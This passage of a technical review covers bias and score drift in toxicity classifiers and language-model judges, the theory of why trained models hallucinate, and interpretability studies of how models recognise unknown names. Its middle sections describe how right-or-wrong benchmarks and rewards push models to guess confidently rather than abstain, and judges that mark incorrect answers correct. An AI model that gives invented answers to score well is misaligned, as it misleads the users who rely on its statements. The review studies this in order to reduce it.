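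Dialect has a similar effect. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, ran 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in Standard American English through toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, and the average toxicity scores were 0.28 and 0.15 respectively. Ghimire assumed that all the tweets were harmless, so real differences in content may explain part of the gap. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, had earlier found racial bias in all five sets of labelled tweets they studied. Classifiers trained on these sets tended to call tweets in African American English abusive at substantially higher rates.

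Some of this bias comes from the people who label the data. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Sap and colleagues in which raters who knew the likely dialect of a tweet were significantly less likely to call it offensive.

Classifiers do not react to all strong language this way. In the original HateCheck study, four systems handled harmless profanity almost perfectly but were only about 18% to 40% accurate on harmless uses of slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that the systems' training data contained plenty of harmless swearing but few reclaimed slurs.

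Classifiers make the opposite error with implicit abuse, failing to flag it. At the cut-off that Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues used, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful statements in ToxiGen but only 20.9% of those in Civil Comments, a collection of news comments in which the abuse is mostly explicit. Amazon's service missed 51.9% in ToxiGen and 8.1% in Civil Comments. ToxiGen is machine-written, so these rates may not hold exactly for other text.

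Perspective's poor result is partly due to the choice of cut-off. Given one hateful and one harmless ToxiGen statement at random, Perspective would score the hateful one higher about 83% of the time, so the scores contain information that a fixed cut-off discards. A lower cut-off would catch more implicit abuse, but it would also raise the false-alarm rate above the 1.2% that Perspective had on this set.

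According to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, Perspective read only the first 501 characters of a text, so it would miss an insult at the end of a long chatbot reply. Its scores also varied between languages. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

### Scores that change over time

Jigsaw retrained Perspective repeatedly, often without telling its users. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts sentences in February 2023. The number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text had not changed.

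Retraining the classifier may well have corrected some earlier mistakes, but it made old and new results incomparable. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of 37 models in the HELM benchmark, OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd on toxic fraction, where first place is the least toxic. One method for reducing toxicity appeared to improve within a few months, as its expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. Anyone who compared fresh scores for a new method with published scores for a rival could have mistaken a change in the classifier for progress.

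### Language models as judges

Many researchers now ask a language model to rate toxicity. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared ten language models with human raters on 521 sentences. Fifteen people rated each sentence from 1 to 7. On average, Perspective's scores were 0.82 points below the human ratings, and those of Detoxify, an open classifier, were 1.03 points below. The language models' averages differed from the human ones by 0.16 points.

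Vaugrante and Hagendorff stretched the classifiers' 0-to-1 scores onto the 1-to-7 scale, which treats a likelihood as a degree of severity. This may explain part of the classifiers' error. The language models' average scores were more accurate than their scores for individual sentences, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. In 83% of the combinations of model, instructions and scale, the typical error was more than half a point per sentence.

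The judge's design also affects the result. Detailed instructions with examples reduced the average bias from 0.21 to 0.12 points. Using a scale from −3 to 3 made the models rate toxicity 0.31 points too high, possibly because they treated 0 as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint.

Language-model judges do not always outperform older classifiers. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compared a language-model judge with human labels on 7,838 texts and found that they agreed on 86.4%. The judge caught 91.8% of the hateful texts, and 81.7% of the texts it flagged were hateful, compared with 89.2% of those flagged by TweetHate, an older classifier. The judge and TweetHate had almost the same F1 score, so the judge caught more hate mainly by flagging more text.

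Language models also have biases of their own. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, studied 1.25 million news comments and found that Claude Haiku 5.5 tends to mistake the word "you" for a sign of abuse. It labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". The table covers only comments that most human raters considered non-toxic.

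| Judge | Flagged, with no "you" | Flagged, with four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12% | 51% |
| A single human rater | 6% | 10% |

This bias can reverse a finding. With Haiku as the judge, measured toxicity rises by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, because replies deeper in a thread address other people more often, but by the human labels it falls slightly. Yue and Vance found the same bias on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia talk pages, but not in conversations between people and chatbots, so it may matter less for grading a chatbot's replies.

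### How far human raters agree

Human ratings are the usual standard for judging both classifiers and language models, but people also disagree with each other. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.68 for toxicity and 0.86 for whether a sentence was positive or negative in tone.

Raw percentages can make agreement between raters look better than it is. The two raters in Wang and colleagues' study, both of them authors, agreed on 87% of their toxicity ratings and called roughly a fifth of the outputs toxic. Two people who each labelled a fifth of the outputs toxic at random would agree 68% of the time.

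Some disagreement among raters is systematic. In a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues, which Sabadin and colleagues summarise, raters with more racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. Averaging more ratings does not remove this bias if most raters share it.

Human ratings are still needed to check an automatic judge on the kind of text it will grade. Gehman and colleagues compared their own judgements with Perspective's on 100 web documents and 100 texts generated by GPT-2. Agreement was 88% on the documents but only 80% on the generated texts.

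### The closure of the Perspective API

Perspective's last day of service will be 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw is not offering direct help with moving to another tool, and it stopped accepting requests for access after February. It says it is closing Perspective because there is now less demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

After that date, nobody will be able to score new text with Perspective or check an old score. To preserve a record, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. They recommend using these scores only for historical comparisons.

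No single tool has replaced Perspective. Detoxify is free and open, but it was trained on Jigsaw's data and covers 7 languages, compared with Perspective's 18. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic whatever the tone or intent. OpenAI's moderation service is also free and sorts text into 13 categories. However, OpenAI can change the model behind it without changing its name, so researchers could again find that their old and new scores do not match.

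Guard models, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, are language models built to check text for safety. Researchers can download them, keep a fixed version, and write their own definition of toxicity into the prompt. They then don't depend on one company's definition, but two studies that use the same guard model with different prompts may measure different things. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open classifiers alongside them, and ask anyone who uses a language model as a judge to publish its settings and instructions.

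Newer systems still struggle to distinguish harmful from harmless uses of similar words. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, ranging from a keyword list to two current multilingual guard models, in 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was less accurate than an individual native speaker. The more capable systems did better in nine of the languages but remained close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with the Latin alphabet.

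## Why does training leave models that make things up?

False statements in the training text cause some hallucinations, but a model would still make things up if they were all removed. Kalai and colleagues prove this in their Nature article and trace the problem to two stages of development. Pretraining produces a model that guesses when it lacks a fact. Post-training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but most of the tests developers use to compare models give no credit for that reply.

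### The "is it valid?" task

The proof connects writing a valid text with the easier task of recognising one. In this "is it valid?" task, a program labels each text "valid" or "error". Half of the test texts come from the training data, which the proof assumes to be free of errors. The other half are chosen at random from all plausible errors. For example, "There is 1 N in PIANO" and "I don't know Zdan's birthday" are valid, while "There are 3 Ls in SPELL" is an error.

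A language model can do this task without further training, because it already gives every text a probability. Let |E| be the number of plausible errors and |V| the number of valid texts. The model's label is "valid" if the text has a probability above 1/|E|, and "error" otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ

The generation error is the probability that a text sampled from the model is an error, and the classification error is the share of test texts that get the wrong label. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the term is about 0.5%. The last term, δ (delta), measures a form of miscalibration. It takes the texts to which the model assigns a probability above 1/|E| and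 is the difference between their share of the training text and their share of the model's output.

The factor of two arises because errors make up half of the test, so each one has a weight of 1/(2|E|). The model labels an error "valid" only if it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the error's weight in the test. It makes the opposite mistake, labeling a valid text "error", when it gives that text a probability of 1/|E| or less. If δ is zero, texts with such low probabilities make up the same share of the model's output as of the training text. Within that share, valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's total output, since each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, and errors make up the rest of the share.

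Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Leaving abstention aside, 364 of the possible replies are errors and one is valid. Each date's probability is below 1/364, so the model labels them all "error". It classifies the 364 wrong dates correctly but mislabels the correct date, which makes up half of the test, so its classification error is 50%. The bound on its error rate is then 100% minus 1/364, or 99.725%, and its actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

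A model that always replies "I don't know" never errs, so the lower bound on its error rate cannot be above zero. If the training text always gives a date, all of this model's output lies above the threshold and none of the training text does. δ is then 1, and the bound falls below zero. A model can therefore avoid these errors, but only by departing from the training text.

Pretraining discourages such departures. If 80% of the training text but only 70% of the model's output lies above the threshold, then slightly raising all the above-threshold probabilities, and lowering the others to compensate, would make the training text more likely under the model. Pretraining adjusts the model to make the training text more likely, so it tends to close the gap. The proof requires only this weak form of calibration, which even a model that assigned every text the same probability would satisfy. It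 also doesn't assume a transformer or next-token prediction, so the same bound would apply to a different kind of network that learned to match the same text.

Santosh Vempala, who co-wrote the article, summarized the result in a December 2025 talk: "if you can't distinguish valid from invalid, you will hallucinate."

### Facts that appear only once

The bound is useful because researchers already know a good deal about why classifiers fail. One reason is that some facts follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from examples, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's birthdays.

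Kalai and colleagues estimate the error for facts of this kind from the singleton rate, the fraction of training examples that state a fact found only once in the training data. If the training data states people's birthdays in 1,000 places, and in 200 of them the person's birthday appears nowhere else in the data, the singleton rate is 20%.

The singleton rate estimates how often the model will encounter a person it has never read about, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Any one of the 1,000 examples would be new to someone who had read only the other 999 if and only if it is a singleton. About 20% of further examples from the same source should therefore concern people whose birthdays are missing from the training text.

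For those people, the right date is unrelated to anything the model has learned, so one could draw it at random after training without changing the argument. However the model labels the 365 dates, it will on average be wrong on half of the test weight for each person. Even if it makes no mistakes about the people it has read about, its classification error is at least half of 20%, or 10%. Doubling that gives a generation error of at least 20%.

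This figure leaves out the correction terms. For N training examples, the full result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18.9% for a billion examples and about 7.7% for a million. For ten thousand, the formula gives no guaranteed minimum. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can come close to the minimum. If it memorises every birthday it has seen and spreads its guesses evenly over all dates for everyone else, its error rate is about 20%.

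The errors in the proof concern facts that never appeared in the training text. The singletons, which appeared once, only indicate how many of these unseen facts there are, and a model may well memorise the singletons themselves. The 20% is an average over questions asked as often as they arise in the training text, so the same model could be right every time about Einstein and wrong almost every time about a private citizen.

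Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the bound. A calibrated model learns to give that reply as often as it appears in the text. But the text reflects what its writers knew, which may differ from what the model has learned.

Country capitals appear many times in large collections of text, so their singleton rate is near zero, and models rarely get them wrong. According to Kalai and colleagues, a follow-up study by Miao and Kearns largely confirms the predicted relationship between hallucination, singletons and calibration. Invented book and article references fit this relationship less well. Authors and publishers mention their work in many places, so the singleton rate should be low, yet false references have been a prominent problem. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum, but it means singletons cannot explain every invented fact.

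The theorem builds on a simpler one that Kalai and Vempala published in 2024, which did not include prompts or abstentions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the earlier framework, a fact is whatever the source of the training text contains. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one.

### Other causes of error

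A model can also fail because it is the wrong kind of model for the pattern. Kalai and colleagues give the example of the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the two before it. After both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", it bases its prediction only on "out of". It therefore has no way to choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind", and must be wrong at least half of the time, however much text it is trained on.

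Letter counting is a modern example, and it is difficult for models because they process text as tokens rather than individual letters. Kalai and colleagues reason that DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 probably had similar training data. If so, R1's correct count of the Ds in DEEPSEEK suggests that V3 failed because of a limitation in the model rather than facts missing from its training data.

Some questions have answers that no known program can compute in a reasonable time, such as what a strongly encrypted message says. A calibrated model that imitates dialogues containing the right answers to such questions will produce wrong ones, even though "I don't know" would be a valid reply.

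Prompts that differ from the training text cause errors. For example, "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" may mislead a model that has seen few questions like it.

Finally, some training text is false. The proof assumes that none is, so real models should make errors more often than the minimum rate it gives. Models repeat errors from their training data, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Post-training reduces some of these, and they are easier to correct than wrong birthdays because the correct information is usually somewhere in the training text.

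### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several papers claim that no language model can be free of hallucinations. The best known is *Hallucination is Inevitable*, in which Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) adapt Georg Cantor's proof that some infinite sets are larger than others. They number all models and all questions, then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's reply, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's reply, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each question must differ from the replies of all the models up to that number, every model is wrong infinitely often.

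The argument is valid, but it shows little about chatbots. Its "truth" is a function built to contradict the models, rather than facts about birthdays or court cases. Each question also has exactly one correct reply, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless it happens to be that reply.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, add an argument from the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer it correctly in all cases. If a language model made only finitely many mistakes on it, adding a table of corrections would produce a program that always answers correctly. Turing's proof rules that out, so the model must make infinitely many mistakes. This proof, too, allows only two replies, "stops" and "does not stop". Mohsin and colleagues observe that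 refusing to answer would reveal the model's incompleteness, but a model can be incomplete without making false statements.

Their version of the Cantor argument also has a slip. They try to make each model fail infinitely often by using the formula k mod (k + 1) to choose which model to contradict on question k. That formula always equals k, so the construction guarantees only one failure per model. The construction by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli does not have this problem.

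A model can be wrong about infinitely many questions without causing harm if people almost never ask them. For example, it might fail on every question longer than a million characters and answer all the others correctly. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that the probability of a hallucination can be brought arbitrarily close to zero, given enough good training data, a suitable training method and some knowledge of how long the inputs will be. They conclude that the impossibility proofs cannot explain the errors people actually meet. Their result has a practical limit, because "enough" data may be far more than exists, as with birthdays, since no collection of text contains everyone's.

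Kalai and colleagues reply more directly that it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates. It could use a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. In its summary of the research, OpenAI also writes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. The theorem does rule out a model that makes almost no errors while matching its training text and facing many facts it cannot know.

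A model that learns to abstain therefore becomes less calibrated, in the special sense of δ. Kalai and colleagues accept this and write that models should be poorly calibrated after post-training. Such a model is poorly calibrated only in that it writes specific answers less often than people do. It can still estimate its chance of being right accurately, and it needs to do so if, for example, it is to abstain whenever that chance is below 75%.

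Abstention also reduces how many questions a model answers, sometimes more than one would expect. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) considers a program that judges whether mathematical statements are true and may abstain. In standard arithmetic, some statements have neither a proof nor a disproof, but a program that always finishes and never gives a false answer must sometimes abstain even on a statement that has one or the other. The result does not apply to simpler systems, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. Imamura stresses that this is a worst-case theorem, which does not predict how often deployed models err.

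*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) describes a different kind of limit. It treats the parts of a network as bidders in an auction, each with some knowledge and each trying to influence the answer. Under certain conditions, the combined answer must carry more confidence than the parts supplied. Karpowicz says this does not prove that the answer must be false, despite the paper's title. In one example, a model has information that two countries were discussing a trade agreement, but not about how the talks ended. It can truthfully report the talks and say that it does not have the outcome, though a user may find this less satisfying than an invented detail, such as a 15% cut in tariffs.

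Hallucination is therefore not inevitable. For any model forced to answer everything, someone can construct a question that it gets wrong, but a model that is allowed to abstain need not state falsehoods. The practical dispute is about how many useful answers it would have to give up to avoid them.

### Why post-training leaves the guessing in place

The theorem does not apply to a model after post-training, because the later stages no longer aim only to match text. Vempala said in his talk that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucinations, and several methods do reduce them. Kalai and colleagues argue that the problem persists because developers compare models on tests that score each answer as right or wrong.

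On such a test, a correct answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and an abstention earn 0. A guess can never score worse than an abstention, and it scores better on average if it has any chance of being right. Even when a model can search the web, guessing is still the better strategy if the search finds nothing.

A penalty for errors can make abstaining the better choice. If a wrong answer loses L points and the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score of answering is p − (1 − p)L. Abstaining earns 0, so answering has the higher expected score only if p is above L/(1 + L). The table shows the result for a model that is 60% sure.

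| Penalty for an error | Confidence needed to answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% | +0.6 | answer |
| 1 | above 50% | +0.2 | answer |
| 3 | above 75% | −0.6 | abstain |
| 9 | above 90% | −3.0 | abstain |

(The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for the 75% threshold as 2, which is a misprint.)

Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics, programming and following instructions. Nine score answers as either right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations can get 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer. Language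 models used as graders also sometimes mark long incorrect solutions as correct.

These scores influence rankings, and developers also use them to choose training data, architectures and algorithms, so a method that reduces hallucination but lowers accuracy may never reach users. This can happen even at OpenAI, whose published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one.

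Users' preferences may also push models toward making things up. Imamura cites experiments by Nirman and colleagues in which many people preferred confident falsehoods to an explicit admission of ignorance. A model trained on the preferences of such people would learn to avoid admitting ignorance.

The argument about benchmarks is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Kalai and colleagues show that most of the tests reward guessing. They did not train the same model under two scoring rules to measure how much of its guessing comes from the rule.

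### Stating the rule in the question

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose open-rubric questions, which state how correct answers, errors and abstentions will be scored. A model can then guess when errors carry little or no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. The researchers want established benchmarks to adopt this format, because separate hallucination tests rarely appear on the leaderboards that developers watch.

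In a case study, they examined whether the format would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. The model answers each question twice and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if not, it abstains. In February 2026, they gave the SimpleQA questions to four frontier models. The table gives the average score per question, first without the method and then with it.

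| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule not stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

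The first column is ordinary accuracy, which the method lowers for every model. The second column is correct answers minus wrong ones, so subtracting it from the first gives the error rate. Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from about 28% of all questions to 9%, and GPT-5's from about 44% to 14%. The method removed about two-thirds of the errors in both cases, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

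With the rule stated, the method raised every score. In the no-penalty case, abstaining would be pointless, so the model instead picked the better of its two answers. The small gains in the third column therefore come from a second attempt at the question, not from better abstention.

Stating the penalty also helped without the method. Grok 4's score with a penalty of 1 rose from 0.02 to 0.22, and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. Models generally abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero when they answered in the ordinary way, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

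An increase in abstention may also have little to do with the stated stakes. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using versions saved at three stages of post-training, for a total of 12 checkpoints. The prompts told the model, in Kalai and colleagues' wording, to abstain if its probability of being correct was below a threshold. Some prompts also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." At a threshold of 75%, adding this line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. The table shows the rates for the final version of each model.

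| Small open model | No added line, 50% | No added line, 90% | Added line, 50% | Added line, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5% | 5% | 95% | 94% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 12% | 8% | 92% | 94% |
| Average of all 12 checkpoints | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |

With the added line, abstention was already at 93% and could hardly rise further. Without the line it had plenty of room to rise, but the stricter threshold lowered it by 5.5 points on average. In four of the other open models Moon tested, abstention with the line was only 38% to 66%, yet it rose by at most 3.4 points under the stricter threshold.

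Other changes of wording affected abstention more than the threshold did. With the threshold at 75%, one paraphrase of the rule led to 35% abstention and another to 10%. A line that permitted abstention without stating a threshold led to 55%.

Moon then showed each model its own earlier answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct and asked whether to give it or abstain, so the models no longer had to judge their own knowledge. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 small checkpoints averaged 0.037. Two larger open models with 14 billion parameters, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but they too barely changed how often they abstained when they had to judge their own answers.

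These results are compatible with those of Kalai and colleagues, whose frontier models did respond to the stakes. But they make a high abstention rate under an open rubric weak evidence that a model abstains based on its chance of being right. A better test is whether abstention rises with the threshold, and whether the model ever answers a question at a strict threshold after declining it at a lenient one. One of Moon's small checkpoints made inconsistent decisions of this kind on 40% of the questions.

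### How later training changes abstention

In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues studied fine-tuning, meaning further training on a small set of examples, with information that was new to the model. According to Kalai and colleagues, hallucination rates fell at first and then rose as training went on. One possible reason for the rise is that such examples reward the model for giving a specific answer where it has no stored fact, and it may then do the same on other questions.

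Preference training can make a model more confident without making it more accurate. In the four small open models Moon tested, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions was on average 9.3 percentage points higher after preference training than after the earlier training on worked examples, while accuracy barely changed. Moon removed most of the extra miscalibration by adjusting each model's temperature, so preference training had made the probabilities more extreme without destroying the information about which answers were likely to be right.

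Reinforcement learning for reasoning often trains models directly on the same right-or-wrong scoring that benchmarks use. The effect on abstention depends on the reward. Suppose a model produces eight replies to a question: one right, five wrong and two abstentions. A common method compares each reply's reward with the average reward of the other seven, and makes the reply more likely if its reward is higher. The table shows the differences for two reward schemes. The second comes from *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026), which uses it for a confidence threshold of 85%. It gives 0.15 for a right answer, −0.85 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention.

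| Reply | Difference with right-or-wrong reward | Difference with penalty for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +1.00 | +0.76 |
| Abstention | −0.14 | +0.59 |
| Wrong answer | −0.14 | −0.39 |

Under the right-or-wrong reward, training discourages abstentions and wrong answers equally. Over many questions, lucky guesses become more common and "I don't know" becomes rarer. If all eight replies to a question fail, every reward is 0 and the question has no effect, so the model learns to guess only from questions it sometimes gets right.

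Reasoning training does not always produce a model that guesses rather than abstains. On SimpleQA, o4-mini almost never abstained, but the later GPT-5-mini, also a reasoning model, declined to answer most of the questions. Current models also differ widely in their hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience. These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of reasoning training because the models differ in many other ways.

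Penalising errors during training to reduce hallucination has been hard to get right. Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, with four variants of reinforcement learning that penalised wrong answers. None of the design changes they compared produced a consistent gain, though each run had only 252 updates, so longer training might do better. Other studies that Moon reviews had mixed results. In one, a model trained this way learned to abstain on everything. In another, a single model that was told the penalty responded only weakly to it, while separate models trained for one penalty each did better.

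Moon tried a more direct method on the small open model OLMo 3 7B, training it on examples of when to answer and when to abstain at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model did not learn the general rule. It answered 31% of the questions at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at the more lenient 30%, which it had not seen in training. With four thresholds in the training examples, the model correctly answered more often at lower thresholds, but a short added instruction could still remove most of its caution. With the original prompt, it answered 1% of the questions at a threshold of 75%. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered more than 93%.

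Filtering a model's answers without changing the model itself worked better in some tests. Terven and colleagues trained a second copy of Qwen3-14B to estimate whether each answer was correct, and showed only answers whose estimate was above a threshold. They compared this with a simpler filter based on the original model's own estimate. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the trained filter let through answers to 30.9% of the questions, compared with 20.2% for the simpler filter, and the share of those answers that were wrong was 14.5% rather than 23.0%. On NQ-Open, the trained filter also beat the simpler one but still scored below a system that always abstains.

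Moon found a similar weakness when testing a filter on the 12 small checkpoints. When Moon tuned the filter on the same kinds of questions as the test, it answered 46% of the questions with 71% accuracy at a threshold of 50%, while the models alone, given the "I abstain" line, answered only 7%. But when Moon tuned it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure people and places, it answered too many questions and, at a threshold of 75%, did worse than abstaining on all of them.

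## What happens inside a model when it makes something up?

When a model invents an answer, it may have no internal sign that it lacks the fact, or it may have one that fails to change its reply. Researchers have found evidence of both. The difference matters because developers could prevent errors of the second kind by using information the network already contains.

Researchers look for such a sign by training a probe, a small classifier that uses the numbers in the residual stream to predict, for example, whether an answer will be wrong. A successful probe shows only that the information is present. To test whether the information affects the reply, researchers change the internal state while the model runs. They can add a chosen pattern of numbers (steering) or remove a component's output (ablation). Most of this work uses small open models, because outsiders cannot inspect the internals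 of commercial ones.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked three small open models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B) about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the residual stream as a combination of a few patterns, called features, drawn from a large dictionary. Across all four types, one feature was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. In Gemma 2 2B, "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men" activated the first feature, while "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men" activated the second.

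Steering with the "unknown" feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. It could also make the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Altering the weights so that no component could write to this feature sharply reduced refusals. Steering with the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it led the model to invent a fact about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

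Part of the effect involves attention. When a model recalls a fact about a player, attention heads in later layers copy information from the position of the name to the end of the prompt. These heads attend more strongly to known names, and steering with the "unknown" feature weakened their attention even to the names of famous players.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, and the same features also affected refusals in the chat model. Post-training seems to have reused a distinction the model learned in pretraining.

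Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The model declines by default because a group of "can't answer" features is active for any question. A familiar name suppresses these features, so Claude answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball but declines to name a sport for Michael Batkin, an unknown person. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model replied that he plays chess. Declining is the default only when the model is acting as the chat assistant. Without the chat format, the same model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball".

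This mechanism can fail because a model may recognize a name without knowing the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. The "known answer" features were active, though less strongly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features enough, the model declined to answer.

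The evidence for this account is incomplete. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and switching on the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Michael Jordan. Anthropic also says that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a sign that the answer itself would be wrong. In Gemma 2B IT, another small open model, they found a feature that is active in text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. Its activity just before the answer predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. This means that, given a random wrong answer and a random right one, the feature would be more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect predictor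 gives 1.

### Why some questions invite an invented answer

Models sometimes answer questions about invented names, and the type of question affects how often they do. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters about invented subjects. They wrote 200 questions for each of 15 relations, such as a company's CEO or a landmark's country, and counted any definite answer as a hallucination.

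Inside a model, a long list of numbers, or vector, represents each subject and each answer. For some relations, a single formula turns the subject's vector into a good approximation of the answer's vector:

o ≈ W s + b

*s* is the subject's vector, *o* is the answer's vector, and W and b are fixed for the whole relation. The researchers fitted the formula on some real pairs and tested it on others. They scored each relation's linearity by how much closer the formula brought the subject's vector to the direction of the correct answer.

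Models invented answers more often for more linear relations. The correlation was between 0.58 and 0.84 depending on the model, so linearity accounts for about 34% to 71% of the variation between relations. Lu and colleagues suggest that a formula that works for any landmark will produce a plausible country even for a landmark that does not exist. For example, a model placed the invented "Tedoso Hall" in the United States. No such formula links a company to its CEO, which may make the model more likely to decline. Models can still invent a CEO, though, and one named "Golan Vekstein" as the CEO of the invented "Dalete Systems".

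The study did not test this mechanism directly. Another possible explanation is that countries and constellations are easy to guess because there are few to choose from. The study's checks suggest that linearity has an effect beyond this, but they do not fully separate the two explanations. Linearity also has a benefit, as the models answered questions about real subjects correctly more often when the relation was more linear.

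### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

A model may also answer a question despite having an internal signal that it is unanswerable. *Abstention geometry*, a forum post about the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, reports that the model represents whether a question has an answer separately from its tendency to abstain. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that produce this tendency.

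The experiments used ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. The unanswerable questions came from three collections. One contains questions with no definite answer, another pairs questions with passages that do not contain the answer, and the third contains questions that need several facts but leaves out a necessary document.

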